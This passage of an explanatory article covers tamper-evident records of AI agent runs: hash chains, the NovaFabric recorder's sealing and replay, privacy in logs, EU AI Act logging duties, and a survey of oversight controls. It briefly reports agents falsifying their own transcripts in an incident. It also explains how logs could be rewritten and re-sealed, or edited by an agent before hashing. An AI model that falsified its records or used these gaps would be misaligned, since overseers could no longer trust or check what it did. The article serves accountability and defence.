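Suppose someone hides the tampering by changing "edit test" to "read test". The letter total falls to 92 and the second hash should now be 785, which doesn't match the stored 795. A careful forger would recalculate the later hashes too, and the chain would then end in 636 instead of 706. The forged chain would look genuine to anyone without a copy of the original 706.

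The toy function is easy to fool because it gives texts with the same letters, such as "tide test" and "edit test", the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

### Sealing and replaying a run

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that applies these ideas to agents. When a run ends, the recorder saves it as a folder of files and lists a hash of each evidence file in a manifest. The user can then seal the manifest with a digital signature and, optionally, a timestamp from an outside service. Sealing also adds an entry to a log of seals. If anyone edits an evidence file after sealing, verification fails. The recorder keeps a separate, hash-chained log of approvals, deletions and policy decisions.

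The seal's signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the manifest, but not who that person was. Its timestamp is only as trustworthy as the service that issued it, since anyone can set up a timestamping service and sign any date. NovaFabric therefore reports some seals as intact but not trusted. An operator who holds the key and the only copies of the logs could still rewrite a run and seal it again, just as the forger could recalculate the toy chain. To rule this out, someone outside the organization has to hold a copy of the hash. NovaFabric has a ledger intended for this, but it doesn't yet send anything to an outside party.

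Replay tests whether the record fits the program that produced it. NovaFabric's "mocked replay" runs the program again and answers each model call with the stored response. By default, it fails if a model call has no stored response or a stored response goes unused, so an auditor could catch some deletions made before the record was sealed. But the replay never calls the model, so it can't show that the model gave those responses. Tools without a stored result run live only if the operator allows that kind of action, which should prevent a replay from placing an order twice.

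The developer labels each feature by how finished it is.

| Label | Examples |
|---|---|
| Works today | Capturing a run, signing it with a local key, inspecting it later, mocked replay |
| Experimental | Changing a recorded response to see what the program does next, rating how well a signer's identity is established, erasing personal data |
| Planned | Recording a run without its content, blocking network calls in the isolated mode |
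| Future design | A five-level scale of human approval, searches across regions |

These are the developer's own labels, and a separately published evaluation covers an earlier release. NovaFabric contains tested code for detecting that part of a distributed run is missing, but its capture command doesn't use that code yet, which matters for agents that use sub-agents.

### What a seal cannot show

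A seal can't show that a record was complete or true when the recorder wrote it. The chain would pass every check even if the recorder had left out agent B's edit to the test or logged it as "read test". In the first case, the chain would contain only "patch caller" and "fix function", with hashes of 099 and 834. In the second, the hashes would be 099, 785 and 636.

Omissions can be accidental. If NovaFabric's recorder fails, the agent keeps working, because the developer didn't want recording to interrupt it. NovaFabric counts the records it drops and puts the count under the seal, so an auditor can see the known gaps. NovaFabric can't count actions it never detected.

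False entries are harder to find. An agent running under NovaFabric can write to the folder that holds its own record, and NovaFabric hashes the record only after the run ends. It flags certain planted files as tampering, but the hashes wouldn't reveal an ordinary edit made before hashing. Agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of some transcripts. A safer design would send each record immediately to storage that the agent can't reach. Similarly, a research venue that required logs couldn't rely on a seal added by the submitter, who could edit the logs before sealing them.

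### Private data in abandoned branches

Abandoned branches can contain more sensitive material than the final output. An agent might open the wrong customer's file and then close it. Its report would rightly leave that customer out, but a full log would include the file. An agent might also print a password while testing a connection that it never uses again.

NovaFabric shows how easily such material can accumulate. It stores the full text of prompts and responses at all four of its recording levels, including "minimal". Its scanner removes secrets that match known patterns but misses passwords, some private keys, login tokens and personal data in general. A separate masking tool can remove some of what the scanner misses. Redaction happens before sealing, so the seal protects the redacted version, and an auditor can't use it to recover what the software removed.

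Deleting private data conflicts with protecting the record against changes. If someone deleted the second record of the toy chain, the third hash would no longer match. One solution is to encrypt a person's data before calculating the hashes and destroy the key if that person asks for erasure. The hashes still match because the encrypted text stays in place, but nobody can read it.

NovaFabric has an experimental version of this method. It works only for runs where the operator named the person in advance, and it doesn't cover images or very large files. A legal hold, which preserves evidence for a dispute, also blocks erasure. NovaFabric's holds aren't specific to one person, so one dispute postpones every erasure request.

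The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits how long organizations may keep personal data. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the AI Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. This minimum doesn't justify keeping private data indefinitely. Deployers must generally keep whatever logs a high-risk system generates, so it is best to exclude irrelevant private material before it enters the log.

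### Records that omit who authorized an action

Even a detailed log may not show whether an agent had permission to do what it did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, and recorded which controls each one clearly described.

| Control | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
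| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

They conclude that traces are often more useful for debugging than for accountability. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorized the recipient, which policy allowed the message, or who can retract it.

The evidence comes from documents, which may not fully reflect what companies do. Some systems may have controls that their developers haven't published, and research papers often have aims other than describing controls. One person did most of the coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no check by an independent second coder. They also didn't count how many actual traces lacked an authorization.

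The earlier table of agent B's branches has the same gap. Its nine fields show that the agent upgraded a library other projects share, but not whether anyone had allowed it to change shared software. A log could fill this gap by recording the request or policy that permitted each action and who approved it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes that logs also show when authority passes between a person and the system, and who is responsible for the final decision. These records would be useful, but the Article's text only weakly supports the legal claim, because it requires logs to identify the people involved only for remote biometric identification.

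Article 26 provides a better legal basis because it requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove the deployer has done this. The deployer needs a record that names the reviewer and states what that person could decide and what would make them intervene.

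### Giving each reader only what they need

Shi and DiFranzo don't recommend keeping everything to close these gaps, because a complete log can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to people who don't need to see them. They propose limiting what a log may be used for, controlling access by role, setting retention periods, and extracting only the evidence a dispute requires. The table applies their approach to agent B's library upgrade.

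| Reader | Purpose | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find the fault | The full attempt, including error messages |
| Auditor | Check the controls | The agent's permissions, the policy in force, the software versions and any override |
| User who assigned the task | Decide what to do next | The upgrade, and whether it is still in place |
| Colleague whose project broke | Get it corrected | The upgrade, the permission claimed for it, the team responsible and how to request a reversal |

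Every version would carry the same identifier for the action, so all four people could refer to the same event. Retention periods would depend on the type of action, and the organization would preserve the relevant records once a dispute began. Preserving them works only if the retention period is long enough for people to discover the harm, and the colleague might not run the broken project for months. Shi and DiFranzo haven't tested whether these measures help.

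Hashes let a reader check an extract without seeing the rest of the log. In the toy chain, someone who receives only "edit test" can use three numbers to confirm that it belongs to the log: the first hash (99), the letter total of the third record (141) and a trusted copy of the final hash (706). Real systems can do the same by putting a hash of each record into the chain instead of the record's full text. The check would expose an altered extract, but whoever prepares the extract still decides which branches the reader sees.
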